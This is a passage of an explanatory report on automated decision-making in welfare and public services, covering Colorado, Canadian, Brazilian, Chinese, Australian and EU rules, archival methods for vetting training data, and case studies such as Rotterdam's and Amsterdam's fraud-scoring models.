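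Only the attorney general can enforce the Act and, until 2030, must usually first give a company 60 days to correct a violation. Enforcement is also on hold because of a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports their argument that the earlier Act violated developers' freedom of speech by imposing "state-enforced orthodoxy" on diversity. That argument looks weaker against the new Act, which contains no duty to prevent discrimination, but xAI may amend its complaint.

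The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after final adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. If the period began on 19 November, it ends on 17 December. The attorney general cannot investigate or penalise any violation that occurs before the fifteenth day after the court rules on that request. The Act remains valid and still takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a company that ignores it that month may therefore never face state action for doing so.

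Businesses wanted more certainty than this pause gives them. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future enforcement. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties.

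### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, based on how seriously its decisions affect people and how easily the effects can be reversed. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. A June 2025 revision gave departments until June 2026 to bring existing systems into line with new requirements.

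This design requires human involvement in the decisions that a later appeal would do least to fix. Its weakness is that departments assess their own systems. If Keller's benefit were federal, one official might place the system at level II because the government can repay three weeks of rent money. Another might choose level III because an eviction is hard to reverse. The level depends on whether the official considers only the payment or also what happens to a tenant who doesn't receive it.

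The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, and does not bind provinces, cities or companies. People can still challenge an unfair federal decision in court.

### Brazil, China and Australia

Brazil's data protection law of 2018 originally gave people a right to have a natural person review solely automated decisions. A presidential measure removed the words "by a natural person" that December, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, saying it would harm start-ups and make credit harder to obtain. Article 20 still guarantees a review, but software may carry it out. An automated review can help a loan applicant who has corrected a wrong income figure, but if the mistake lies in the model, the same model will repeat it. In December 2024 the Senate passed an AI bill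 with a right to human review for high-risk systems, and the bill then needed the lower house's approval.

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair and forbids unreasonable price differences between customers. When an automated decision has a major effect on their rights or interests, people can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. A refusal implies that someone must decide again, but the article does not specify what that person must know or examine. People can sue if an organisation rejects their request, a remedy that Californians and Coloradans lack under their new rules.

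Australia's new duties, which start on 10 December 2026, concern only transparency. Government agencies and most larger businesses must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions their programs make alone, which kinds they substantially contribute to, and what personal information the programs use. The duties don't give anyone a right to a human reviewer or to an explanation of a particular decision. Had they existed in 2015, the government would have had to disclose that a program generated Robodebt's debt demands, but recipients would still have had to find their old payslips themselves.

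## Choosing the data: what archivists, historians and other humanities scholars add

A reviewer who clears Rosa Keller's flag corrects one decision, but the city will score the next claimant with a model that learned from the same old records. Archivists and historians specialise in working out how such records were made and what is missing from them. Their methods can reveal that a label doesn't mean what developers assumed, or that staff never looked at whole groups of cases. The scholars who recommend these methods for AI have not measured whether the methods make predictions more accurate or fairer, so the argument for using them rests mostly on mistakes they could have caught.

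### Who made the record, and why

Historians have a routine for judging documents, called source criticism. According to *Hybrid Intelligence for Digital Humanities* (de Boer and Stork, 2024), it involves assessing a source's quality, completeness and bias, and the ethics of collecting and using it. Someone choosing data for a predictive system can ask four questions about each column.

1. Who made this record, and what did that person know at first hand?
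2. Whom was it for, and what did its maker want to achieve with it?
3. What did its terms mean to the people who used them at the time?
4. What is missing, and why?

The Dutch city of Rotterdam would have benefited from asking these questions. It investigated some of its 30,000 welfare recipients each year, and from 2017 it used a model to flag suspected cheats. Lighthouse Reports (2023) counted 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. Some of the data was officials' impressions. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that recipients who appeared shy to a social worker fared worse.

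A social worker may have noted the shyness to help a colleague find the person suitable work. The recipient may have been nervous because the official had power over her income, or quiet because she was speaking a second language. Another social worker might not have recorded it. Once the remark is a number in a spreadsheet, it looks as reliable as a date of birth, and a developer can't see how little it has to do with fraud.

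### Keeping a record tied to its origins

To an archivist, a record's provenance is who created it, for what purpose and in what circumstances, and what has happened to it since. European archivists made provenance the basis of their work in the nineteenth century. Archivists keep each creator's records together, separate from anyone else's, and in the order the creator left them. A letter that is puzzling by itself may make sense beside the letter it answers.

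Developers often merge tables from several offices and drop the column that names the office, because it seems useless for prediction. If one office used the code "fraud" only for forged documents and another also used it for late paperwork, nobody can tell which definition applies to a given record.

AI researchers use the word "provenance" too, but usually to mean a file's technical history and who owns the rights to it. An agency could prove that a column came from its benefits database on 3 March and that nobody has altered it since, and still not know what its codes meant.

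Archivists once looked for a single creator behind each set of records, but many now recognize more than one. The archival scholar Tom Nesmith gives the example of a journal that a fur trader kept on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. The trader wrote the words, but he was following an Indigenous practice of writing on bark. A family later preserved the journal, and editors turned it into a book in 1999. A benefit file also has several makers. The claimant fills in a form, an employer supplies the wage figures, a clerk types them in, and a programmer has already decided which options the clerk's menu offers. An error can enter at any of these points, so it helps to record who supplied each column of data.

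### Four levels of selection

Archivists cannot keep everything, so they practise appraisal, a reasoned and recorded judgement of what to keep and leave out. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, recommend it as a model for AI developers. They interviewed archivists at the Hoover archives in California, where committees handle the two broadest of four levels of selection and professional curators and processors handle the rest. The last column of the table applies the method to Keller's city.

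| Level | What people decide | Example from Keller's city |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Which subjects the collection exists to document | Wrong housing payments, whether too high or too low |
| Collection policy | What to collect, what to refuse and where to look | Claims since the last change of form, from every office; nothing from social media |
| Appraisal | Whether a particular source fits the mission, is authentic and has lasting value | Accept the investigators' files; reject a list of anonymous tips |
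| Processing | Which individual items to keep, and how to index them | Correct the label where a tribunal overturned the finding; remove a neighbour's medical letter |

Starting with the mission statement can change the project. If the city wants to find both overpayments and underpayments, its investigation files are a poor source, because investigators look for people who received too much. Hardly any file will concern a tenant who received too little. A team that starts with the files may never notice that underpayments are missing, since the files contain plenty of other errors for a model to learn from.

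Archivists also record what they left out. An entry in the city's log might read, "1,200 files from before 2019 excluded, because the code 'irregularity' also covered mistakes by our own staff." Someone who later finds that the model performs badly on long-standing tenants would have a likely explanation.

The team should write such entries as it works. *(Doing) Computational History* (Lang, 2026) describes a project that trained software to recognise alchemists' equipment in early modern images. Even the people who had done the work struggled afterwards to reconstruct the many small decisions they had made about the data.

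A checklist can help with this record. Lee (2022), in *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage*, wrote one for projects that use library, archive and museum collections, but a benefits agency could answer most of the same questions about its data:

- Who assembled the collection, for which organisation and with whose money?
- How did they decide what to include?
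- If the originals were on paper, who chose what to scan, and how did they scan it?
- Has anyone since removed items or added information?
- What remains unknown about any of this?
- Was it necessary to use machine learning at all?

The question about scanning matters because Lee found that software could not match the same photograph of the Black American scholar W. E. B. Du Bois across four digitised newspaper pages, after microfilming had distorted it. Microfilm tends to turn darker skin into a solid dark patch. Software in a benefits office could similarly misread a faint photocopy of a payslip.

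The question about what is unknown may be the most useful, because it gives staff a place to admit what they don't know. Lee tried the checklist on five existing projects and revised it using colleagues' comments, but warns that completing it does not remove the need for further scrutiny.

### Past fraud investigations as a dataset

Suppose Keller's city decides that its label, "an investigator found an error", is too broad, and considers training a new model on the 3,000 case files that investigators coded as fraud. Before anyone trains the model, an archivist and a historian of the welfare system examine the files.

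They first try to establish what officials meant when they recorded "fraud". The archivist draws 200 files at random and reads them in full. In 90, the investigator describes deliberate concealment. Another 70 describe a misunderstanding of the form, and 40 contain no explanation. Fewer than half of the labels clearly mean what the developers thought they meant. Retired investigators might be able to explain the rest. For example, the old software may have let staff stop a payment only if they entered the code for fraud.

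After reviewing hundreds of the alchemical images, Lang was similarly surprised to find that the name of a piece of apparatus often depended more on its use than on its shape. The algorithms had not revealed this. An official category may likewise reflect what staff needed it for more than the claimant's actions.

Real fraud records have been much worse than those in this example. A developer who trained a model on Michigan's computer-made fraud findings, most of which reviewers later judged wrong, would have taught it to repeat the state's mistakes. Findings can also become doubtful years later. NL Times' *Benefits agency re-examining 460 fraud cases over illegally collected data* (2023) reports that the Dutch benefits agency UWV reopened 460 closed cases to check whether a fraud algorithm had been decisive in them. The algorithm used data the agency had collected illegally from visitors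 to its websites. A copy of the agency's records made before the cases were reopened would still list those 460 people as fraudsters.

The next task is to find out which cases nobody opened. Suppose two districts each have 5,000 claims, 500 of which contain an error. Staff open a random sample of files in each district and find every error in them, but they open four times as many files in the northern district.

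| | North | South |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Claims that contain an error | 500 | 500 |
| Files that staff opened | 1,000 | 250 |
| Errors that staff found | 100 | 25 |
| Errors found, as a share of all claims | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors found, as a share of opened files | 10% | 10% |

If the developers count every unopened claim as correct, the north appears four times as risky as the south, although the risk is the same in both. Using only the opened files solves the problem here, but only because staff chose them at random. Suppose the southern office had instead opened files only after a tip-off and found errors in 100 of its 250 files. Its error rate would then be 40 per cent, and it would appear four times as risky as the north. The developers cannot tell from the spreadsheet alone how staff chose the files. They might find out in an afternoon from an old memo on how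 to choose cases, or from a conversation with someone who worked there.

Earlier software may also have chosen the cases. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that from 2018 Rotterdam automatically investigated thousands of people with high scores, so the city's later files partly reflect its own model's scores. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how national use of an older Dutch fraud scorecard officially ended in 2020, while several municipalities kept using separate software with the same formula. A historian who knew only the official end date would misjudge how those municipalities selected their later cases.

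The last task is to trace how the categories changed. Official categories can change a great deal even when they seem to describe something fixed. According to Jo and Gebru, the US census offered three options for race in 1860, "White", "Black" and "Mulatto", and eight in 1890. What counts as fraud or debt depends even more on the law at the time. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefit ended in 2019, so a debt of €10,000 in a 2016 file may correspond to one of €500 in a 2020 file.

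The historian can make a timeline of every change to the law, the forms, the codes and the software, and mark each file with the rules that applied to it. The team can then convert old codes into new ones where the meaning is clear. It should leave files with unclear codes out of the training data and record the exclusion in the log.

Source criticism can help to explain why a model treats groups differently, but it does not replace the ordinary statistical tests that reveal the difference. Rotterdam's model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who were not fluent in Dutch. Somebody who knew the history of Dutch welfare might have questioned these inputs before the city used them. A simple comparison of scores between groups would also have revealed the pattern, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to check for it. The city paused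 the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that some of the data could bias the results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

### The text behind language models

An agency that uses a language model to draft rulings, as Nevada does, depends on data it had no part in choosing. Developers first train such a model on pretraining data, an enormous collection of text mostly from the internet. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) argue in *An archival perspective on pretraining data* that these collections work as informal archives. Developers use automatic filters to decide what to include, a task archivists call appraisal.

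The filters can also remove writing by and about particular groups of people. The makers of C4, a widely used collection, removed every page that contained any word on a list of "bad words". A later investigation found that the list missed much harmful language and disproportionately removed pages that mentioned sexual minorities and pages in African American English. Other developers keep text that resembles Wikipedia because they assume it is high quality, but such filters tend to reject writing by people from poorer, less educated and rural areas. Many benefit claimants come from these groups. A model trained on little writing like theirs might misread their letters, though Desai and colleagues did not test this.

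Archivists often consult experts and members of the groups that offensive material insults, then mark or explain the material instead of deleting it. Nobody could do this by hand for billions of pages, but Desai and colleagues suggest that affected groups could help to set the criteria for automatic filters. They also want developers to record why and how they excluded material. This is feasible even for large projects. ROOTS, a collection in 59 languages that more than 1,000 researchers helped to build, comes with documentation of many of its makers' choices and a tool for searching the text.

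Jo and Gebru worked through an older example, WebText, which OpenAI collected to train its GPT-2 model. It contains 8 million documents linked to by users of the discussion site Reddit, where each link had at least three more votes for it than against. American Reddit users were disproportionately young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement that would have limited WebText to research, and another for a companion collection of everyday American English from people who write little online. For the companion collection, staff could record interviews in rural towns and immigrant neighbourhoods, for example. Jo and Gebru did not build it, so nobody knows how much it would have improved the model.

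A benefits agency can't redo a developer's appraisal of the data, but it can ask for the record of exclusions before it signs a contract, and test the model on letters from its own claimants.

### Can a dataset be representative?

Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, urge AI researchers to stop trying to build a "representative" dataset and instead describe the perspectives a dataset contains. They argue that no dataset can be representative, because every collection reflects someone's choices, and some people left no records or had no say over the records others made about them. In their view, unequal power causes these gaps, so more data or better statistics cannot fully repair them. Their advice seems to conflict with Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which requires training data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative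 for their purpose.

The clash is smaller than it looks, because "representative" has two meanings here. Statisticians call a sample representative of a particular population, such as this year's housing claims in Keller's city. The city can get a roughly representative sample by drawing claims at random. Klein and colleagues are writing about generative AI and mean representative of all human culture, and nobody could make a list of that to sample from.

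Their warning still applies to the random sample. The sample would contain the right proportion of claims from each district, but investigators would still decide what counted as fraud. It would also leave out tenants who were entitled to help but were too afraid of an investigation to apply. The city should therefore draw the sample and describe its limits. An agency that used "never representative" as an excuse to rely on whatever files it had would have worse data than a random sample would provide.

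Filling the gaps also has drawbacks. Lang suggests checking who is missing from a collection and adding new material, perhaps a fifth of the total. For a historian this may mean scanning neglected letters, but for a benefits agency it may mean investigating people whom nobody suspects. The wish for more data can easily lead an agency to break the law, as UWV did when it tracked visitors to its website. Sometimes it is better to leave a gap and take account of it when using the model.

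### Should archives become data at all?

Some archivists object to turning archives into data at all. Michelle Caswell, a professor of archival studies, argues that it can strip archives of their context and meaning. Her statement, "Against Archival Collections as Data", appears in *Collections as Data* (2023), a set of papers for a working meeting. Padilla takes the opposite view in *On a Collections as Data Imperative* and wants to treat every digital object in a collection, from manuscripts to websites, as data so that people can ask new questions about it.

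Padilla's case is strong for a researcher who wants to trace a phrase through a million newspaper pages and can go back to any page that looks odd. Caswell's objection is stronger in a benefits office. A fraud file may contain a letter from the tenant explaining that her brother had borrowed her bank card. In the training data, the file becomes one row with a 1 in the last column, without the explanation. The city can reduce the loss by keeping the file number in every row so that staff can find the original. It can also decide never to use some records as inputs, such as notes from a confidential conversation about mental health.

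### Does the advice fit official records?

Jo and Gebru say that lessons from archives apply best to unstructured data such as text and photographs, but most software for benefits, credit or tax uses structured records, with numbers and codes in fixed columns. Lee's checklist and the proposals by Klein and colleagues also come from work on cultural material, so these methods for choosing data may not work for records such as wage tables.

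The questions of source criticism apply to data better than its procedures do, as a British example shows. *Bias in Big Data, Machine Learning and AI* (2023) describes how the National Health Service linked each patient's hospital records using a program that required exact matches on details such as NHS number, date of birth and postcode. The program missed 4.1 per cent of the links it should have made, and these errors disproportionately affected ethnic minority patients, largely because of how the service had allocated NHS numbers.

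Researchers then tried a method that estimated how likely two records were to belong to the same person, even if the NHS number was missing. The share of missed matches fell from 7 to 2.3 per cent for emergency admissions of Black patients between 1998 and 2003, and from 6.8 to 2.2 per cent for patients from very deprived backgrounds. The stricter program had seemed safer, and only someone who knew how the numbers had come about would have suspected otherwise.

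The distinction between text and tabular data is also becoming less important, because language models can now process the letters and notes in a case file. An agency that gives them this material is working with the kind of data archivists know best.

### Costs, biases and missing evidence

Full appraisal takes a lot of money and time. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that full-time staff and detailed records cost a great deal at the scale of modern datasets. Lang, who supports this kind of work, spent years on the alchemical images and repeatedly doubted whether the results justified the labour. At half an hour per file, the archivist in Keller's city would need 100 hours, or less than three weeks, to read a sample of 200 files, compared with most of a year to read all 3,000.

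Scholars have biases too. Archivists now advise others on missing voices, but archives concentrated on governments and the social elite until historians became interested in ordinary lives in the 1960s. Jo and Gebru concede that careful selection gives power to those who select, but argue that several people working at several levels are safer than one engineer alone. This is true only if those people notice different things. A claimant may know better than a committee of archivists how a missed bus comes to be recorded as a "failure to cooperate".

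Some archives let the people who appear in records help describe those records. Mukurtu, a platform for Indigenous communities, lets them use their own labels and restrict who sees sensitive items. Critics of such projects worry that quality falls as the number of contributors grows. An agency could take a smaller step and ask a few former claimants to read the list of codes.

Agencies also need to choose the right kind of scholar. The American Historical Association quotes Caswell's complaint that people in the humanities don't seem to realise that professional archivists have master's degrees. An archivist knows how to appraise and document a collection, and a historian of welfare is more likely to know why a code changed in 2012, but a literary scholar may know neither.

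Even the right expert can achieve little without influence. *Reciprocal Collaboration* (Cushing, Little and Osti, 2026) describes a "parachute" approach, in which a project brings in an outsider to advise on one aspect and gives that person no say in the rest. If the archivist in Keller's city arrives after the managers have chosen the label, she can only document a bad choice, so she needs to take part when the city writes its mission statement.

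Cushing and colleagues also report that humanities research is little used in AI and that few studies explore how to put its ideas into practice. In one exception, a series of design workshops, computing students were open to such ideas but felt a tension with their field's focus on results. Desai and colleagues add that developers have little empirical evidence to guide their choices of pretraining data, so the usual alternative to appraisal is not well tested either. The NHS figures measure the difference between two ways of matching records, not the effect of adding a humanities scholar to the team.

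An agency could run that test itself by having two teams build models from the same files, with an archivist and a historian on only one team, from the choice of label onwards. Experienced caseworkers would then check a random sample of new claims without seeing either model's scores, and the agency would compare the two models' false flags and missed cases for each group of claimants. Until someone publishes such a comparison, an agency can easily justify three weeks of reading old files, but would find it harder to justify the cost of a permanent appraisal department.

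## Governing the data so that predictions can be relied on

An archivist can tell Rosa Keller's city what its old records mean, but the city must also check what a model learns from them and whether it keeps working after launch. Most data faults can be found only by comparing many cases, so even a careful caseworker who reads one file at a time will miss them. Finding them requires data governance, which is the set of rules, records and duties that determine what data an organisation collects, how it checks them and who is responsible for them.

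Sambasivan and colleagues (2021), in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, use the term "data cascade" for an early data problem that causes trouble much later. They interviewed 53 people who build AI for serious uses such as health, farming and credit in India, Africa and the United States, and 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade. A medical robotics team lost four months of data because nobody had documented the fields and collaborators changed the format without understanding it. Other problems took two or three years to appear. The interviewees were describing their own projects, so the 92 per cent measures how common cascades are among builders and can't tell us how many systems make wrong predictions.

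### A label that measures the wrong thing

American health systems use software to find patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, used the records of about 6,000 Black and 44,000 white patients at one hospital to examine a widely used program. The program used each patient's predicted costs as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost about US$1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At any given score, Black patients were therefore sicker. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

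Testing the program's accuracy would not have revealed the fault, because the program predicted costs equally well for both groups. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with a direct measure of health. They then worked with the program's maker on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre.

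Comparing possible labels does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method that estimates how easily a model can learn each label for each group of patients. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the data, was enough to choose the least biased of three labels: chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs. Keller's city could not use the method yet because its files contain only one label, the investigator's finding. Experienced caseworkers would first have to recheck a random sample of those findings.

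### Two districts with the same number of offenders

Uneven checking made the north of Keller's city look riskier than the south, and ordinary testing would not have shown the mistake. Suppose two other districts, one in the east and one in the west, each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 break the same rule. Inspectors catch 30 per cent of the offenders in the east and 10 per cent in the west.

| | East | West |
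|---|---:|---:|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Offenders in the records | 30 | 10 |
| Offenders nobody caught | 70 | 90 |
| Risk the model learns | 3% | 1% |

The model learns a threefold difference in risk that does not exist. If the developers test the model on records they set aside, it will pass, because those records have the same fault.

One remedy is to give the model fewer inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that an extra input can make predictions worse when the label is only a stand-in for the real outcome. Removing the district column would make this model better at predicting who offends, though worse at predicting who gets caught. The remedy fails if another column, such as the postcode, reveals the district.

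To check whether the difference is real, the agency can send the same inspectors, with the same instructions, to 200 randomly chosen people in each district. They should find about 20 offenders in each. If three-quarters of the 200 offenders really lived in the east, the inspectors would find about 30 there and 10 in the west. Samples of 50 would be too small, because chance could easily produce seven offenders in one district and three in the other.

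### Decisions that create their own evidence

The fault gets worse once the model decides where inspectors go. Suppose inspectors first visited 300 random people in the east and 100 in the west, and found 30 offenders and 10, which is one in ten in both districts. From these records, the model estimates that the east is three times as risky, so the agency again makes 300 of its 400 visits there. Inspectors again find 30 offenders in the east and 10 in the west, which appears to confirm the model. If a manager sent all 400 visits to the east, inspectors would find 40 offenders there and none in the west.

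Every inspector in this example judges every person correctly, yet an honest person in the east is three times as likely to get a visit. Reviewers who confirm flags without checking them would make the problem worse, because their confirmations become next year's labels. The agency can break this feedback loop by reserving some visits for people chosen at random, perhaps 50 a year in each district, and combining the results over several years.

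Police records present a harder problem because misconduct may have shaped them from the start. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) studied predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime to help the police decide where to send officers. They identified 13 American jurisdictions that had a documented history of unlawful or biased policing and had also been involved with such software, and they closely examined Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County in Arizona. According to DataEthics.eu's *US experience with predictive policing and dirty data*, they found strong evidence that Chicago's system used tainted data. They thought any such system in New Orleans was extremely likely to do the same, but they could not establish the extent of the problem because too little information was public.

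Schultz explained in *Predictive policing is tainted by 'dirty data,' study finds* (2019) that the team chose its sites because misconduct and predictive software overlapped there. The study therefore can't show how common the problem is nationwide, and it did not count wrong predictions. Its main lesson for data governance is that extra random checks can't repair every dataset. If officers planted evidence or falsified reports, the agency has to exclude those records.

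### Missing people and mistaken matches

A model may also work badly for people who hardly appear in its training data. In a panel discussion recorded in *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026), statistician Xihong Lin gives an example from genetics. Over 20 years, researchers conducted 86 per cent of one common type of genetic study in European populations. Scores that use these studies to predict disease are about half as accurate for Asian populations as for Europeans, and about a quarter as accurate for African populations.

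An average over all patients could hide this if most of them were European. The developers need to measure false flags and missed cases separately for each group. If a group is too small to measure reliably, they need to collect more data or limit the system's use for that group.

Other faults arise when an agency combines databases. Suppose Keller's city looks for undeclared wages by matching 10,000 claimants against 500,000 workers by surname and date of birth. Two unrelated people might share a surname one time in 1,000 and a date of birth one time in 25,000, so both would match by chance in one pair in 25 million. The city is comparing 5 billion pairs, so it should expect about 200 matches between a claimant and a stranger, and most of these will affect people with common surnames.

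A false match gives the model an accurate wage for the wrong person. The city can estimate how often this happens by having clerks compare a random sample of matches with the original records. The National Health Service example showed that the city should also check the pairs the program failed to match.

### Information from the future and changes over time

A model can look excellent in testing because its training data contain information that nobody will have when it makes a real prediction. Engineers call this leakage. Suppose the city's old files include the number of letters sent to each claimant. Investigators send several letters after they find an error, so the model learns to associate many letters with high risk. In testing, it catches nearly every error. But when Keller applies, nobody has written to her yet, so the model has to assess her claim without its most useful information.

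Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields, often producing overoptimistic results. Checking for leakage means recording when staff fill in each column, deleting any information that would not exist when the prediction is made, and looking again if test results are surprisingly good.

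Information that was once useful can also stop being useful as conditions change. A new form or a rise in rents can alter what an ordinary claim looks like. Developers often test a model on randomly chosen records from the same years as the training data, which hides the problem. It is better to train on claims up to 2024, for example, and test on claims from 2025. Someone must also keep measuring errors after launch, because tests on old data cannot show how claims will change later.

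### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Amsterdam's welfare model failed even though the city took more care than most. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer applicants while finding more of the applications with errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

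The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm whose workings people can inspect. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. It persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project altogether. Only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to run an algorithm on all of them.

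Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

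The developers tried to correct the bias by nationality, but not the bias against men. In the training data, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among applications marked "investigation worthy", and did the reverse among the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion that the model had learned. Wrongful flags became almost equally common in both groups, and an internal test showed a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy.

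A model can be fair on one measure and unfair on another. Suppose 40 of 100 applications from one group contain errors, and 20 of 100 from another. In each group, a model flags three-quarters of the applications with errors and a quarter of the correct ones.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors flagged | 30 of 40 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct applications flagged | 15 of 60 | 20 of 80 |
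| Share of flags that are false | 33% | 57% |

The model flags correct applications at the same rate in both groups, but a flag is far less reliable in the second group. If groups differ in how often they make errors, no imperfect model can equalise all three of the rate of false flags, the rate of missed cases and the reliability of a flag. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were false. The reweighting also left parents worse off relative to people without children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model balanced for nationality could still discriminate against groups such as migrant women.

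In mid-2023 the city used the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. According to the Pulitzer Center, caseworkers also reviewed each application separately, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced their initial screening. If it had, the city had no direct comparison of the model and caseworkers on the same applications.

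Part of the failure arose because cases marked "investigation worthy" were far more common in the training data than among real applications. If half the cases in a model's training data are positive but only 7 per cent of real cases are, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of only about 9 per cent. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 120 of them and 98 men, an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The project manager wanted another 12 months, and the city could have continued testing without consequences for applicants, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost roughly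 €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city's checks exposed the failure before it could affect many more people, but the city never arrived at a system it could defend. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose biases it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, considers this an evasion, and he has a point, because the city promised a report on bias among its staff and then postponed it several times. Still, the flaws in the old process did not justify continuing to use an unproven model to direct investigations.

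Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026) that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and that it may be better to prevent fraud. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply. Such a system would also have data faults, but a false flag would usually lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

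### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will turn many of these checks into legal duties for makers of high-risk systems from December 2027. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires the data used to train, validate and test a model to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's own summary leaves out "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty sound impossible to meet.

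The maker must record where the data came from and the original purpose of collecting them. It must also state what it assumes the data measure. Under this rule, the health program's developers would have had to write down that they were using cost as a measure of need. The maker must look for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and take steps to correct them. It must identify gaps in the data and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* reproduces a passage of the preamble that also applies the quality standard to labels.

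Article 10 sets no maximum error rate and specifies no particular test for leakage or false matches. A technical standard may fill some of these gaps. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the European standards bodies' work on the article, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes a draft with ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. But a dataset can score well on all four and still produce a bad system. Amsterdam did much of what Article 10 demands. It documented its data, looked for bias and tried to correct the worst of what it found.

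### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To find out whether a model treats disabled tenants worse than others, a city needs to know which tenants are disabled, even if it has deleted disability from the model's inputs. But data protection law restricts the use of this information because it counts as sensitive data.

The AI Act originally allowed only the makers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the EU moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to makers and users of other AI. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that harmful bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, or from tools outside the high-risk category. The new article permits these organisations to look for bias but does not require them to.

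The use must be strictly necessary. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- the organisation limits re-use and applies strong security, such as replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
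- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The European Commission wanted to require only that the use be "necessary". In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the stricter test, National Law Review reports. Lawmakers restored it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that civil society groups still opposed the extension because it could lead to more collection of sensitive data.

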